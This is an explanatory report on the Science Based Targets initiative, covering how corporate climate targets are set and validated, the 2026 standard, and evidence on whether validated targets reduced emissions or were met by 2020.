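The manufacturer in the earlier example emits 100 thousand tonnes a year in scopes 1 and 2 and 900 thousand in scope 3. To seek SBTi's approval, it could begin with a commitment. SBTi's *Corporate Net Zero Standard How To flowchart* defines this as a formal statement that the company intends to develop a target and submit it within 24 months. The statement needs no figures, and companies can skip this step.

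The manufacturer then calculates its emissions, chooses a target and submits both. Reviewers check whether the target covers enough of the manufacturer's emissions and cuts them fast enough. If the target passes, SBTi lists it on a public dashboard and the manufacturer can call it science-based.

If a company misses the submission deadline, SBTi marks its commitment as removed. In March 2024 it did this to more than 200 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart. Microsoft and Unilever kept their approved nearer-term targets and lost only the listing for the net-zero targets they had promised but not submitted.

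Removal brings bad publicity but no fine, and a company can still submit a target later. Even so, the UN expert group had found that few voluntary schemes were equipped to do what SBTi was doing. But SBTi was penalising companies for late paperwork, and its rules had no comparable penalty for a company that submitted on time and then let its emissions rise.

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) judged targets only in advance, and it acknowledges that it had no standard way of assessing progress afterwards. It required companies to review their targets every five years, but not to set new targets when the old ones ended.

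A validated target could also leave out a lot of emissions. Under the older rules, a company whose scope 3 emissions exceeded 40% of its total had to set a near-term target for only 67% of them. The manufacturer could leave out almost 300,000 tonnes, three times its scope 1 and 2 emissions. SBTi now calls the 67% threshold arbitrary and says it often led companies to choose the emissions that were easiest to cut.

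Even so, the number of companies with validated targets rose by 40% in 2025 and passed 10,000 in January 2026, according to SBTi. At the end of 2025, another 2,589 companies had committed to setting targets but had none validated.

### From a global budget to a yearly cut

The science behind a science-based target starts with the global carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide people can emit before warming passes a given level. In Orian Peer's round numbers, the budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C is about 3,000 billion tonnes. People had emitted about 2,500 billion by 2020, which left 500 billion, or little more than a decade of emissions at the current rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year.

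The next step is to spread the remaining budget over time. If the world halves its emissions between 2020 and 2030 and then cuts them steadily to zero by 2050, it emits 7.25 times its 2020 total in the first decade and 4.75 times that amount in the next two. With 2020 emissions of 40 billion tonnes, the total is 12 × 40 = 480 billion tonnes, slightly under the budget.

The next step is to turn the budget into a target for one company. Under SBTi's simplest method, absolute contraction, every company must cut its emissions at about the rate the world needs to. For scopes 1 and 2 and a 2020 base year, the minimum cut is 4.2% of base-year emissions each year, or 42% by 2030. If the manufacturer's base year were 2020, its limit for 2030 would be 58 thousand tonnes.

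SBTi uses a second method for industries that cannot cut that fast. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates how much steel the world will need and how cheaply steelmakers can reduce emissions, and gives the steel industry a share of the budget. In Orian Peer's example, the industry average has to fall from 2.42 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel in 2020 to 1.71 in 2030, a cut of 29%. Steelmakers that start above the average have to improve faster than cleaner ones.

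This is an intensity target, so a growing steelmaker could meet it and still emit more. The industry would stay within its share if other steelmakers shrank, but not if all steelmakers grew faster than the IEA expected.

### The choices behind the label

Orian Peer compares this process to a country setting up a tax system. Experts work out how much revenue the country needs, and legislators then decide who pays. The legislators start from the experts' figure, but it does not determine the tax brackets. Similarly, the IPCC supplies the figure for how much the world must cut, and SBTi decides who should cut. Peer worries that SBTi's decisions gain authority from the IPCC's research, though he does not accuse SBTi of claiming that its targets follow logically from climate science.

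The most important of these choices is to start from each company's current emissions. Suppose two factories make the same amount of the same product, but one emits 100 tonnes a year and the other 50. If both follow the global path, the first may emit 1,200 tonnes over thirty years and the second 600. The first gets twice the allowance because it emitted twice as much at the start. Researchers call this grandfathering.

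In the Paris Agreement, governments refused to require every country to cut emissions at the same rate. Americans emit about six times as much per person as Indians, and the United States' past emissions are about seven times India's, so few people thought the two countries should cut at the same rate. But if poorer countries cut more slowly, richer ones have to cut faster to stay within the carbon budget. Governments could not agree on a formula, so each country set its own target. SBTi gave companies a formula whose simplest version is close to the equal-rate rule that governments had rejected.

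Dividing the emissions budget by industry involves a different judgement. Orian Peer describes a 2023 report on aviation by Peeters and colleagues, which criticises models that divide emissions to minimise the total cost of the transition. Cutting emissions from planes is expensive, so these models give airlines a larger share. They also assume that people will fly more, although whether extra flights should get part of the budget is a political question.

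Reisinger, Cowie and colleagues (2024) argue in *Science-based targets miss the mark* that grandfathering makes these targets very attractive to wealthy or high-emitting companies. Almost any other fair way of sharing the effort would require such companies to cut emissions much faster than the global average. If they only match the average, and poorer companies cannot keep up, the world falls short. They found that almost 90% of companies with 1.5°C targets were in advanced economies and fewer than 1% were in Africa.

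Those figures are weaker evidence than the argument itself. Many of the large listed companies that investors press for targets are in advanced economies, so a stricter method could have produced the same geographic pattern. Membership has also spread, with the number of Asian companies with validated targets growing by 53% in 2025, though more than half of those companies are Japanese and Africa still has only 62.

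Equal cuts also have practical advantages. A company can calculate its target without arguing about its wealth or history, and outsiders can easily check the calculation. Reisinger and colleagues accept that universal rules make it harder for companies to argue for exceptions. They propose letting companies choose from a wider range of options, provided the companies disclose and justify their choice and face regular outside scrutiny. They admit that companies might pick whichever option requires the least of them.

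### The dispute over offsets

Companies have the most trouble with scope 3 emissions, because other firms and customers produce them. In April 2024 SBTi's trustees announced that companies would be able to use environmental certificates, including carbon credits, against these emissions. Many SBTi staff objected in a letter that called for the board to withdraw the statement and for the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, to resign. SBTi then said it had not changed any rules. Amaral left that summer, citing personal reasons.

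Reisinger and colleagues set out an argument for allowing credits, which can send money to places with little capacity to cut emissions themselves. A ban holds that money back, so emissions there fall more slowly and leave more carbon dioxide to remove later. Reisinger and colleagues also accept the main objections, that many credits are of poor quality and that rich companies may buy them instead of cutting their own emissions.

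The disagreement is largely about what a company would do if it could choose between buying credits and cutting emissions in its supply chain. If the manufacturer could buy credits at $5 a tonne, while cleaner steel cost it $100 for each tonne saved, it would have little reason to press its steel suppliers. The climate would still benefit if each credit represented a real cut. If four-fifths of them did not, as in the earlier forest example, most of the cuts the manufacturer counted toward its target would not have happened.

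SBTi's June 2026 standard still excludes carbon credits from targets but gives companies more scope to use other certificates. A company that cannot trace or replace the steel it buys may, under certain conditions, pay for low-carbon steel that someone else uses. It must report this as a contribution to the wider system, separately from cuts in its own emissions. Hans and Mooldijk point out that SBTi's 2025 review of the research found "limited consensus" on whether such certificates can support claims of emission cuts.

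Credits and other climate spending count instead towards a voluntary recognition scheme with three levels. The lowest covers 1% of a company's emissions at a price the company chooses. The manufacturer, which emits 1,080 thousand tonnes, could reach the middle level by spending $20 a tonne on a tenth of its emissions, about $2.2 million a year. The top level, at $80 a tonne on all of its emissions, would cost about $86 million. From 2035, larger companies will also have to support carbon removals equal to at least 1% of their emissions.

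### The June 2026 standard

SBTi chair Francesco Starace explains the overhaul in the foreword to the *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026): "Commitment is not the hardest part. Delivery is." Companies had told SBTi that they set targets in good faith and were then held back by suppliers they did not control and technology they could not yet buy.

In the table, "larger companies" means large companies in any country and medium-sized ones in high-income countries. The first column combines SBTi's two earlier sets of rules, one for near-term targets only and one for net-zero targets.

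| | Older rules | June 2026 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Transition plan | Not required | Required, and larger companies must publish it |
| Check on progress | No standard procedure | An assessment at the end of each five-year target |
| Net-zero target | Required only under the net-zero rules | Optional |
| Near-term scope 3 target | At least 67% of scope 3, if scope 3 exceeds 40% of the total | Every category with at least 5% of scope 3, with some exclusions, for larger companies only |
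| Scopes 1 and 2 | One combined target | Separate targets |

The transition plan has to set out the main steps towards the target and what they depend on, and the company's highest governing body has to approve the target. SBTi checks that the plan contains the required elements, but leaves others to judge whether it would work. This will be hard to tell when a company chooses the new "asset transition" option for scope 1, which lets it plan its cuts around the dates when it will replace its furnaces or vehicles. SBTi does not expect these companies to publish detailed investment plans, because the plans are commercially sensitive.

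The check on progress is also limited. Within a year of the target date, the company assesses its own progress, and larger companies must have a third party assure the result. A body that SBTi recognises then reviews what the company has reported. SBTi dropped the name "performance assessment" partly to avoid overstating that body's role. In *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*, Watson (2026), who heads SBTi's corporate standards, calls the change a move to "recognition of company-reported progress".

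Companies now pursue targets on a "best-efforts" basis. A company that misses its target can stay in the scheme if it reports the obstacles, explains how it will deal with them and sets a steeper target for the next five years. SBTi has not yet published the minimum progress it will require.

The steeper target doesn't make up for all of the delay. Suppose the manufacturer has scope 1 emissions of 40 thousand tonnes in 2025 and plans to cut them in a straight line to zero by 2050. It would emit 500 thousand tonnes in total. If it makes no cuts until 2030 and then follows a straight line to zero by 2050, it has to cut 2 thousand tonnes a year instead of 1.6 thousand, but it emits 600 thousand tonnes in total, a fifth more. The formula for past emissions that SBTi dropped was meant to prevent this.

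Making net-zero targets optional is a smaller change than it may seem, because companies could already have only a near-term target validated, and by the end of 2025 about three-quarters of them had done so. SBTi says the option carries over now that one document replaces both sets of rules. But a company can now meet the "Corporate Net-Zero Standard" without a net-zero target, and its customers may not realise this.

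SBTi also considered making every company announce a net-zero goal before validation. In the second consultation, 86% of respondents supported public disclosure of such goals, but some companies feared the scrutiny. SBTi's lawyers warned that a company with a public goal and no solid plan could face greenwashing claims. SBTi dropped the proposed announcement and required internal approval instead. Companies therefore avoid making an empty promise, but outsiders have one less statement to hold them to.

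### Reach and rigour

Larger companies can now set a scope 3 target in three ways. They can promise to cut their scope 3 emissions, set separate targets for particular activities, such as buying steel, or promise that a growing share of their direct suppliers or customers will set science-based targets and, over time, make progress on them. In its early years, this third kind of target promises only that other companies will set targets. Hans and Mooldijk know of little evidence that this approach works. It may also bring SBTi new customers.

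More broadly, they complain that two similar companies could now set targets that can't be compared, and SBTi would validate both. They also object that a company may leave out the emissions from customers using its products. SBTi says this exception is tightly constrained and requires its approval.

Under its old standard, the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) validated the ultra-fast-fashion company Shein's 2030 and 2050 targets as consistent with 1.5°C, the same status it gave H&M. H&M has promised to cut emissions 56% by 2030 and to use only renewable electricity across its supply chain. Shein has made that electricity promise only for its own operations, but its value chain produces 95% of its emissions. According to Hans and Mooldijk, Shein's 2030 target would let it more than double its emissions from 2021 levels.

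A target can allow a company to emit more than it did a few years earlier if the base year comes after a period of rapid growth. A company that emitted 100 tonnes in 2021 and 280 in its base year could promise a 25% cut by 2030 and still emit 210 tonnes that year, more than twice its 2021 emissions. The new standard's rule on recent base years would not prevent this, because it leaves earlier growth out of the calculation. A fast-growing company would still benefit, since the same percentage cut allows more emissions when the starting point is higher.

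Hans and Mooldijk think that SBTi may end up recruiting as many companies as possible instead of identifying the best ones, and suggest a separate "Gold" validation for leaders. Reisinger and colleagues had wanted more flexibility, but only if the companies with the most money and expertise were asked to do more. SBTi has excused small companies, and medium-sized ones in poorer countries, from some requirements, including scope 3 targets. It has not asked the richest companies to compensate by going beyond the average.

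The two standards will overlap for about a year. Validation under the new one should open in early 2027, and SBTi says companies may use the old rules until 31 January 2028, although the deadline in the new standard is the end of 2027. Targets that SBTi validates in that period may therefore have met quite different requirements.

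## Whether validated targets led to larger emission cuts

SBTi claimed in a progress report, cited by Sun and colleagues, that companies with validated targets cut their emissions faster than companies without them from 2015 to 2021. According to ESG Post's *Science-based targets strengthen business performance and climate impact*, 86% of companies in an SBTi survey said they decarbonised faster after adopting a science-based target, and 92% reported a neutral or positive effect on their long-term financial performance.

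Survey respondents knew how fast their emissions had fallen, but not how fast they would have fallen without a target. ESG Post quotes a manager at The Economist Group, which set its first science-based target in 2021 and by 2024 had cut its emissions 34% from their 2020 level. But emissions were falling at many companies in those years. In the figures from *Emission Impossible*, the median S&P 500 company's scope 2 emissions fell by a similar proportion between 2021 and 2025, even without counting certificates.

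### Why a raw comparison misleads

If the companies that seek SBTi's approval are the ones already cutting their emissions, they will show larger cuts than other companies even if the targets have no effect. There is direct evidence that this selection problem affects SBTi's members.

Sun and colleagues found that larger and more profitable companies, and those with better environmental ratings, were more likely to win approval, while companies with higher emissions were less likely to. Bolton and Kacperczyk found a similar pattern among companies in the same industry. They also compared each company with itself over time and found that it was more likely to join SBTi when its direct emissions had fallen.

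The choice of base year can also inflate reported cuts. Across targets of all kinds, Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies tended to pick a base year in which they had emitted more than in the two years on either side. The effect was larger among heavy emitters. If a company normally emits 100 tonnes and picks a year in which it emitted 110, it can report a 9% cut just by returning to normal.

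Part of a target's period may also have passed before SBTi approves it. In 2015, SBTi approved Pfizer's promise to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 20% between 2012 and 2020, three years into that period. Giesekam and colleagues (2021) found that companies had met many targets within a year of approval, which was a result of this timing. But most of the targets they assessed were on track, and just under half of the companies were behind on at least one, so SBTi had not simply approved what companies had already achieved.

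### Comparing each company with a similar one

The difference-in-differences design, which Hastreiter used to study Climate Action 100+, deals with part of this problem. If emissions fell from 100 to 85 at companies with approved targets and from 100 to 92 at similar companies without them, the estimated effect of the targets would be the 7-point difference. This estimate is right only if emissions in both groups would have followed the same path without the targets. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the two groups' emissions moved together in the years before approval.

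To compare similar companies, Sun and colleagues used each company's revenue, workforce, profit margin, environmental rating and emissions to estimate how likely it was to have its targets approved by SBTi. They then paired each approved company with an unapproved one that had about the same estimated likelihood. This left 754 companies in 43 countries, half of them with targets approved between 2016 and 2021. They counted total scope 1 and 2 emissions but left out scope 3 because fewer companies disclose it and the figures can jump when a company changes its estimation method.

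Emissions at companies with targets were about 10% lower than they would otherwise have been (coefficient −0.103, p < 0.05), before adjusting for changes in the companies' size, profits and environmental ratings. Adjusting for these changes reduced the difference to about 8.5% (coefficient −0.089), which was just short of statistical significance. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to a cut of about 16%.

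The estimates grew with time since approval. The table shows them by year, with the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, in brackets. The percentages are converted from the coefficients, which are differences in the logarithm of emissions.

| Years since approval | Coefficient | Approximate difference in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.035 (0.034) | −3% |
| 1 | −0.033 (0.042) | −3% |
| 2 | −0.091 (0.067) | −9% |
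| 3 | −0.144 (0.089) | −13% |
| 4 | −0.284 (0.146) | −25% |
| 5 | −0.735 (0.236) | −52% |

Only the last estimate is statistically significant, and it rests on six companies that had their targets approved in 2016. If one of them closed a large plant, the estimate could change a great deal. Most of the companies with targets had them approved in 2020 or 2021, so the study could follow them for a year at most, during the pandemic.

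Sun and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter way of pairing companies, which left 172 with targets. The overall difference was then about 9%, and the difference in the fourth year was about 27%. Both were statistically significant, but the fourth-year figure came from nine companies. The difference disappeared when they measured each company's emissions relative to its industry's average (coefficient −0.003). The estimates for yearly percentage changes in emissions were too noisy to be useful.

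The most reasonable reading is that approval may have been associated with an emission cut of somewhat under 10%, but the study was too small and too early to confirm it. "No significant effect" would mislead readers if they took it to mean that Sun and colleagues had shown the effect to be zero.

The pairing also left differences between the groups, because Sun and colleagues did not require paired companies to come from the same industry or country. The comparison group includes 23 energy companies and 15 Chinese companies, while the group with targets has no energy companies and one Chinese company. The group with targets has more British companies (40 to 22) and more German ones (24 to 12). If European governments pushed emissions down faster than governments elsewhere, some of the difference in emission cuts would come from their policies. The two groups followed similar paths before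 the targets were approved, which makes this less worrying but does not rule it out, because many of those policies grew stricter during the study.

### Which companies improved

Sun and colleagues asked whether targets did more to help companies that were already clean or those with the most emissions left to cut. Clean companies have the staff and experience to cut emissions, but they may have used up the cheap options. Dirty companies have more cheap options left but know less about how to use them.

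The cleanest 10% of companies in each industry showed no significant extra improvement. Among the cleanest 20%, companies with targets cut emissions about 22% more than other companies with targets, and among the cleanest 25%, they cut about 18% more. The dirtiest companies showed no extra improvement at any cut-off. Sun and colleagues suggest that these companies found the targets too hard or never meant to meet them.

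This finding is weaker than it looks. Only the two widest of the six cut-offs tested gave a significant result. The study also re-sorted companies each year by total emissions, so a company that made deep cuts after approval could enter the "clean" group because of those cuts. Clean companies would then appear to benefit most from targets even if every company had started equally dirty. Sorting companies once, by their emissions before approval, would have avoided this.

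The study also tested whether climate targets draw money and attention away from other environmental and social work, a common objection to them. Companies' overall environmental and social ratings did not change significantly after their targets were approved. The ratings combine many measures, so they could miss worse performance on one of them, such as water use.

### Why the studies disagree

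*A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) reviews 20 studies that use SBTi data. Several compare emissions, including work by Berg et al., Romito et al. and Gehrke et al., and master's theses by Schuiling and Zhang. The table lists these with the two studies described above.

| Study | Companies with SBTi | What the study counts | Years of SBTi data | Result for emissions |
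|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romito and colleagues | 254 | Commitments and targets, separately | 2015–2017 | Lower than at similar companies |
| Bolton and Kacperczyk | 455 | Commitments and targets | 2015–2019 | Small fall after joining |
| Zhang | 143 | Targets | 2018–2019 | About 5% lower |
| Schuiling | 962 | Commitments and targets, separately | 2015–2021 | No significant effect |
| Berg and colleagues | 616 | Commitments and targets, separately | 2016–2021 | No evidence of later cuts from setting targets |
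| Sun and colleagues | 377 | Approved targets | 2016–2021 | About 8.5% lower, not significant |
| Gehrke and colleagues | 15% of the sample | Commitments and targets, together | 2015–2022 | 4–15% lower |

One reason the results vary is that a commitment, which needs no figures, is much weaker than an approved target, and many companies never get beyond a commitment. Among companies whose revenue Kaspereit could find, slightly under half of those that had joined SBTi intending to set a near-term target had one approved by September 2024. If approved targets reduced emissions by 10% and commitments alone did nothing, a study with equal numbers of companies in each group would find an average cut of 5%, which might be indistinguishable from zero in a small sample.

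In Bolton and Kacperczyk's study, companies that joined SBTi had lower scope 1 emissions one and three years later than others in the same industry. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In other tests, they found a statistically significant fall in emissions after companies made commitments, but the fall was larger for targets reported to CDP, which has looser criteria, than for commitments to SBTi. If SBTi's criteria caused the cuts, one would expect a larger fall for SBTi commitments.

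The studies also count different emissions. Renewable energy certificates can lower market-based scope 2 emissions but not scope 1, so a study that adds the two scopes together may credit a target with cuts that mostly reflect certificate purchases rather than lower physical emissions. This could explain why Sun and colleagues found a larger effect than Bolton and Kacperczyk did for scope 1 alone, though neither study tested this explanation.

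Freiberg, Grewal and Serafeim (2021) got a more encouraging result by asking a different question. They used CDP data on 1,752 listed companies from 2016 to 2019 to compare science-based targets with other targets set by the same company, so a company's size or general enthusiasm for climate action could not explain the difference. Targets became harder when companies moved them to the science-based standard, so companies were not just relabeling old promises. Companies also invested more in carbon-cutting projects and expected larger savings from them.

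Sun and colleagues describe these savings as higher carbon reductions, but the abstract that Kaspereit reproduces calls them "expected". A new heating system expected to save 1,000 tonnes a year may save only 600. The study is good evidence of harder targets and more investment, which should eventually lower emissions, but it did not measure whether emissions fell.

Berg and colleagues found that setting a target with SBTi made no detectable difference to later emissions once they accounted for assurance, an outside check on the emissions figures a company reports. Companies that obtained assurance cut their emissions intensity by 3.3%. SBTi checks a target before the company starts, whereas assurance checks the results, and managers may care more about results they know someone will check. But well-run companies may be more likely both to pay for assurance and to cut emissions, so selection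 could also explain this finding.

### The companies missing from the list

Until early 2023, SBTi deleted companies from its public list if they committed to a target but missed the deadline for submitting it. The downloadable file kept no record of them, so researchers who used it to identify SBTi's members missed these companies, an error known as survivorship bias.

Suppose 100 companies commit, 75 cut emissions by 10%, and the other 25 drop out and cut nothing. The average cut is 7.5%. A study based on a later copy of the list would include only the 75 and report 10%.

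Kaspereit rebuilt the full list from 1,379 archived copies of SBTi's website and matched 8,298 companies to a financial database. At worst, in 2021, a researcher relying on a single copy would have missed 25.3% of the companies that belonged in the analysis. Kaspereit expected the proportion to be much lower for listed companies, but it was about as high, which Kaspereit attributes to the large share of listed companies among those that joined SBTi in its early years.

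Of the studies in the table, only Bolton and Kacperczyk's used archived copies to fill these gaps, according to Kaspereit. Several others used a single copy. Freiberg and her co-authors used companies' answers to CDP instead of the list, and found only nine mismatches between those answers and SBTi's records. Kaspereit doubts that this would work as well now that more than 20,000 companies, many of them private, answer CDP's questions.

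The bias matters most for studies of commitments, because SBTi deleted expired commitments but not approved targets. Sun and colleagues studied approved targets, so the bias should affect their results less. But they included only companies that still disclosed their emissions in the latest year, so both of their groups leave out companies that had stopped reporting. Nobody has yet used Kaspereit's list to estimate the effect on emissions, so the size of the error in earlier studies is unknown.

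### Studies with a longer follow-up

Li, Peng and Zhang (2025), in *The role of science-based targets on carbon mitigation*, found that companies cut emissions significantly, but only several years after adopting science-based targets. This fits the pattern in Sun and colleagues' estimates. A delay is plausible, since a company may wait for a furnace to wear out before replacing it, and a wind farm takes years to build.

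The same pattern could appear even if there were no delay. Only companies that joined early can have five years of results, and they may have been keener than those that joined later. Sun and colleagues suggest that many later companies adopted targets for marketing or because others pressed them to. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to check whether companies approved in 2020 and 2021 also improve in their fourth and fifth years. That data now exists for the 2020 group and is arriving for the 2021 group.

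Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026), in *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms*, make the strongest claim, that adopting a science-based target is a significant catalyst for emission cuts, and they present their evidence as causal. They also found that a company's past emissions are the best predictor of its future emissions. A company whose emissions were already falling will probably keep cutting them, so the causal claim depends heavily on how well they separated the target's effect from the existing trend. They think companies with larger carbon footprints have more room to cut, which seems at odds with Sun and colleagues' finding that cleaner companies gained most.

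Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) studied long-term net-zero pledges instead of SBTi's approvals. Their estimates mostly point to gradual emission cuts after a pledge. They also found that management practices often improved before the pledge, which complicates every before-and-after comparison. If a company starts reorganising to prepare a target, the estimate is too low because some of the target's effect falls in the "before" period. The estimate is too high if the company was reorganising anyway and the target came out of that work, since the target then caused little of the later cuts.

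### Validation as a sign and as a cause

SBTi's approval is a reasonable sign that a company takes its emissions seriously. Companies with a record of setting and achieving ambitious targets are more likely to have it, and Bolay and colleagues (2024) found that companies usually made less progress on ambitious targets than on easier ones, except where SBTi had approved the ambitious targets. But much of this evidence concerns companies that joined before 2021. If later companies joined mainly because their customers or investors expected it, approval is a weaker sign for them. Approval may also be better evidence of what a company has already done than of what it will do next.

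The evidence that validation changes what companies do is strongest for the targets they set. Grewal describes a trade-off in which managers who set their own standard keep some influence over the target, while those who accept an outside standard gain credibility. Accepting an outside standard does seem to lead to harder targets and more spending, but it is less certain that emissions then fall further. Most estimates point to a modest extra cut, and several are statistically indistinguishable from zero. An extra cut of up to 10% over the first few years fits most estimates, but the effect could be smaller if companies that seek validation would have cut more anyway.

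Even if real, an effect of that size would barely reduce total emissions unless the heaviest emitters took part. If companies responsible for a fifth of an industry's emissions all had their targets approved and cut 9% more than they otherwise would have, the industry's emissions would be 1.8% lower. Bolton and Kacperczyk found only a weak link between the number of companies making commitments and the growth of all listed companies' emissions, though it was stronger in Europe. The 2025 journal version of their paper still describes the overall effect as small. Oil and gas companies could hardly have contributed cuts through validated targets, because SBTi had no standard for them and removed 17 of them from its list in early 2023.

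## What happened when targets reached their deadline

Most studies of SBTi's approvals end years before the approved targets do, so they can't show whether companies kept their promises. Companies tend to choose round years, and 2020 was the first deadline that a large number of targets reached. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with targets for that year. By the companies' own account, 633 of them (60.8%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) failed. The other 320 (30.7%) never reported the outcome, and Jiang and colleagues say that these targets "disappeared".

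### Which targets the study counted

Jiang and colleagues took the targets from companies' answers to CDP. They kept a target if it covered scope 1 or scope 2, applied to more than 80% of the company's emissions in that scope, and ended more than three years after its base year. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), an earlier working paper on the same companies, reports that Korean Air had one 2020 target that covered 5% of its emissions and another that covered 94%. Only the second went into the sample.

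The average target that passed these tests was a total cut of about 24%, or roughly 3% a year. The 1,041 companies emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of scope 1 greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5% of the world total.

A target counts as achieved if the company most recently reported 100% progress or a status of "achieved". A company could reach its target early, as BMW did in 2017 with its 2020 target. A target counts as failed if the company still reported on it in 2021 but had not met it. It counts as disappeared if the company last reported on it before 2021 and had not met it by then.

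Some companies had more than one target, and there were 1,541 targets in all. A company that failed any target counts as failed. A company that met one target and went silent on another counts as achieved, so the 320 include only companies that went silent on all their 2020 targets.

The sample also leaves out companies that stopped answering CDP altogether, because the researchers assumed that mergers and similar events explained most of these exits. That was true of Dell, whose parent company took over the reporting. But a company could also stop answering because it had bad news, and the sample would leave it out too.

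Nobody audited companies' claims that they had achieved their targets. A company could meet its target by using renewable energy certificates or choosing a convenient base year, and CDP would still record the target as achieved. As a check, Jiang and colleagues compared the emissions cuts that companies credited to measures such as energy efficiency and renewable power. In the working paper, the yearly cuts of companies that missed their targets were about three percentage points smaller than those of successful companies in the same industry and year. So the labels are somewhat informative, although this check also relies on what companies told CDP.

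### The 320 that went silent

Some companies replaced a 2020 target with a later one. Hyundai Motor told CDP in 2018 that it had adjusted its target to fit the South Korean government's goals and the Paris Agreement, and had moved the target year to 2030 and 2050. Others abandoned theirs. Finnair had promised to improve its emissions intensity by 17% between 2013 and 2020, and by 2019 it had achieved 54% of that improvement. In its sustainability report for 2019, Finnair called the target "unreachable during the coming year", and it did not report the outcome in 2020. Anyone who read the 2019 report could have guessed the result, so companies that stopped reporting on a target did not always hide its likely failure.

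Only 15% of the 320 companies that stopped reporting did so in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of these cases. As a group, the 320 had also been further behind schedule in earlier years than the companies that met their targets.

Jiang and colleagues estimated how many of these companies would have missed their targets. Among those with absolute targets, 63.2% reported 2020 emissions above what the target allowed. The researchers could not check intensity targets because they did not have the output or revenue figures that companies had divided their emissions by.

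The study does not extrapolate further, but if 63.2% of all 320 silent companies missed their targets, they would add about 202 failures to the 88 reported. The total of 290 would be 28% of the 1,041, more than three times the reported 8.5%. The share could range from 8.5%, if every silent company met its target, to 39%, if none did.

The extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. Intensity targets are easier for a growing company to meet, which would lower the number of misses. But factory closures and grounded flights in 2020 helped companies meet absolute targets and did much less for intensity ones. It seems safe to say that companies with bad results were far less likely to report an outcome. Among the 721 that did report one, 12% had missed their targets.

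However, the silent companies had cut emissions through efficiency and renewable power about as much as the successful ones. They may have made real savings but increased their output so much that total emissions still exceeded the limit. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some may have been doing well and moved to a harder target.

### Where companies met their targets

The table uses the firm counts from Jiang and colleagues' article. A few firms lack data on press freedom or media coverage, and rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

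| Group | Firms | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industries with lower emissions | 358 | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Industries with higher emissions | 683 | 56% | 10% | 34% |
| Countries with a freer press | 652 | 65% | 6% | 29% |
| Countries with a less free press | 388 | 54% | 12% | 34% |
| More media coverage of the firm's emissions | 510 | 64% | 7% | 30% |
| Less media coverage of the firm's emissions | 509 | 58% | 10% | 32% |
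| No mandatory environmental disclosure | 291 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Mandatory environmental disclosure | 750 | 57% | 9% | 34% |

Unsurprisingly, success varied by industry. About 71% of health care and financial companies met their targets, compared with 51% in materials, the sector that includes steel and cement. An insurer's scope 1 and 2 emissions come mostly from bought electricity, which it can cover with certificates, but those certificates don't cover emissions from a cement kiln. Energy companies went silent about their targets most often. Of the 28 in the sample, 15 met their targets, 11 (39%) went silent and only two reported a failure.

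Jiang and colleagues take the results for press freedom and media coverage as a sign that outside monitoring helps. Monitoring may help, but these are simple comparisons that do not adjust for company size or wealth, and the gap for media coverage is small enough that chance could explain it.

The result on mandatory disclosure is odd, because one would expect companies that must publish environmental information to have better records. Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. Companies under closer scrutiny may find it less damaging to let a target disappear than to miss it publicly. Or companies that face no such rules may be freer to exaggerate, so some of the targets they report as achieved may not mean much.

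Another possible explanation is that the comparison is largely between American companies and everyone else. The United States supplied 215 of the companies in the study and had no federal climate disclosure rule, so its companies probably make up most of the group of 291. South Korea had the highest proportion of disappeared targets. If other Korean companies reset their targets to match the government's, as Hyundai did, national policy could explain some of those disappearances too.

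The working paper notes that the rules also may not have covered targets. Britain has required companies to disclose scope 1 and 2 emissions since 2013. Of the 105 British companies in the study, 69 met their targets, three reported missing them and 33 did not report the outcome. A law that requires a company to publish its emissions does not make it report whether it met an earlier target, so someone else has to find the target and compare it with the published emissions.

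### Who heard about the failures

Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their 2020 targets, and all twelve had met them. The researchers also looked for the 2020 sustainability reports of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and found 78. In 26 of these reports, the company acknowledged the miss. Sixteen companies did so plainly, like the hotel group IHG, which wrote that its emissions had ended the period 10.2% higher, "meaning we did not achieve our target". In the other ten reports, readers had to compare the promised figure with the actual one. Some of the remaining companies wrote about their targets for 2030 or 2050 instead.

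Journalists reported on three of the 88 failures and on none of the disappeared targets. All three companies had already acknowledged missing their targets. Journalists also covered only 48 of the 633 companies that met their targets, including every company that issued a press release about its success.

The researchers searched only headlines published before 2022, so their search ended less than three months after CDP gave investors the 2020 results. They would have missed later articles and any that mentioned a failure only in the body. Still, the search for the published article used more keywords than the one for the working paper. It found 48 companies with coverage of a success, where the first search had found 14 articles, but the number of failures in the press stayed at three.

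The trade publication Trellis swapped the study's counts of successes and failures in its article *The consequences of missing emissions targets*, reporting that just 88 companies had hit their targets and 633 had failed.

### No visible penalty for failing

Jiang and colleagues looked for penalties in four places, starting with the stock market. Investors could have learned the outcome when CDP released its data on 11 October 2021, when a company published its sustainability report, or when a news article appeared. The researchers measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's price change that the whole market's movement does not explain, and found none that were significant in the three days around any of these dates.

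That result is ambiguous on its own. Some investors may be pleased that a company did not spend money on cutting emissions while others are annoyed, in which case the price might not move but trading volume should rise. Volume did not rise significantly either, which suggests that investors ignored the news or never saw it.

The researchers also looked for a penalty in shareholder proposals on environmental issues, the tone of environmental news about the company, and environmental scores from MSCI and Refinitiv's Asset4. They used a difference-in-differences comparison of companies that missed their targets and companies that met them, and found no significant penalty on any of these measures. The result was the same when they excluded the industries hit hardest by the pandemic, and when they included only high-emission industries. Investors also had not reacted in earlier years to news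 that a company was behind schedule.

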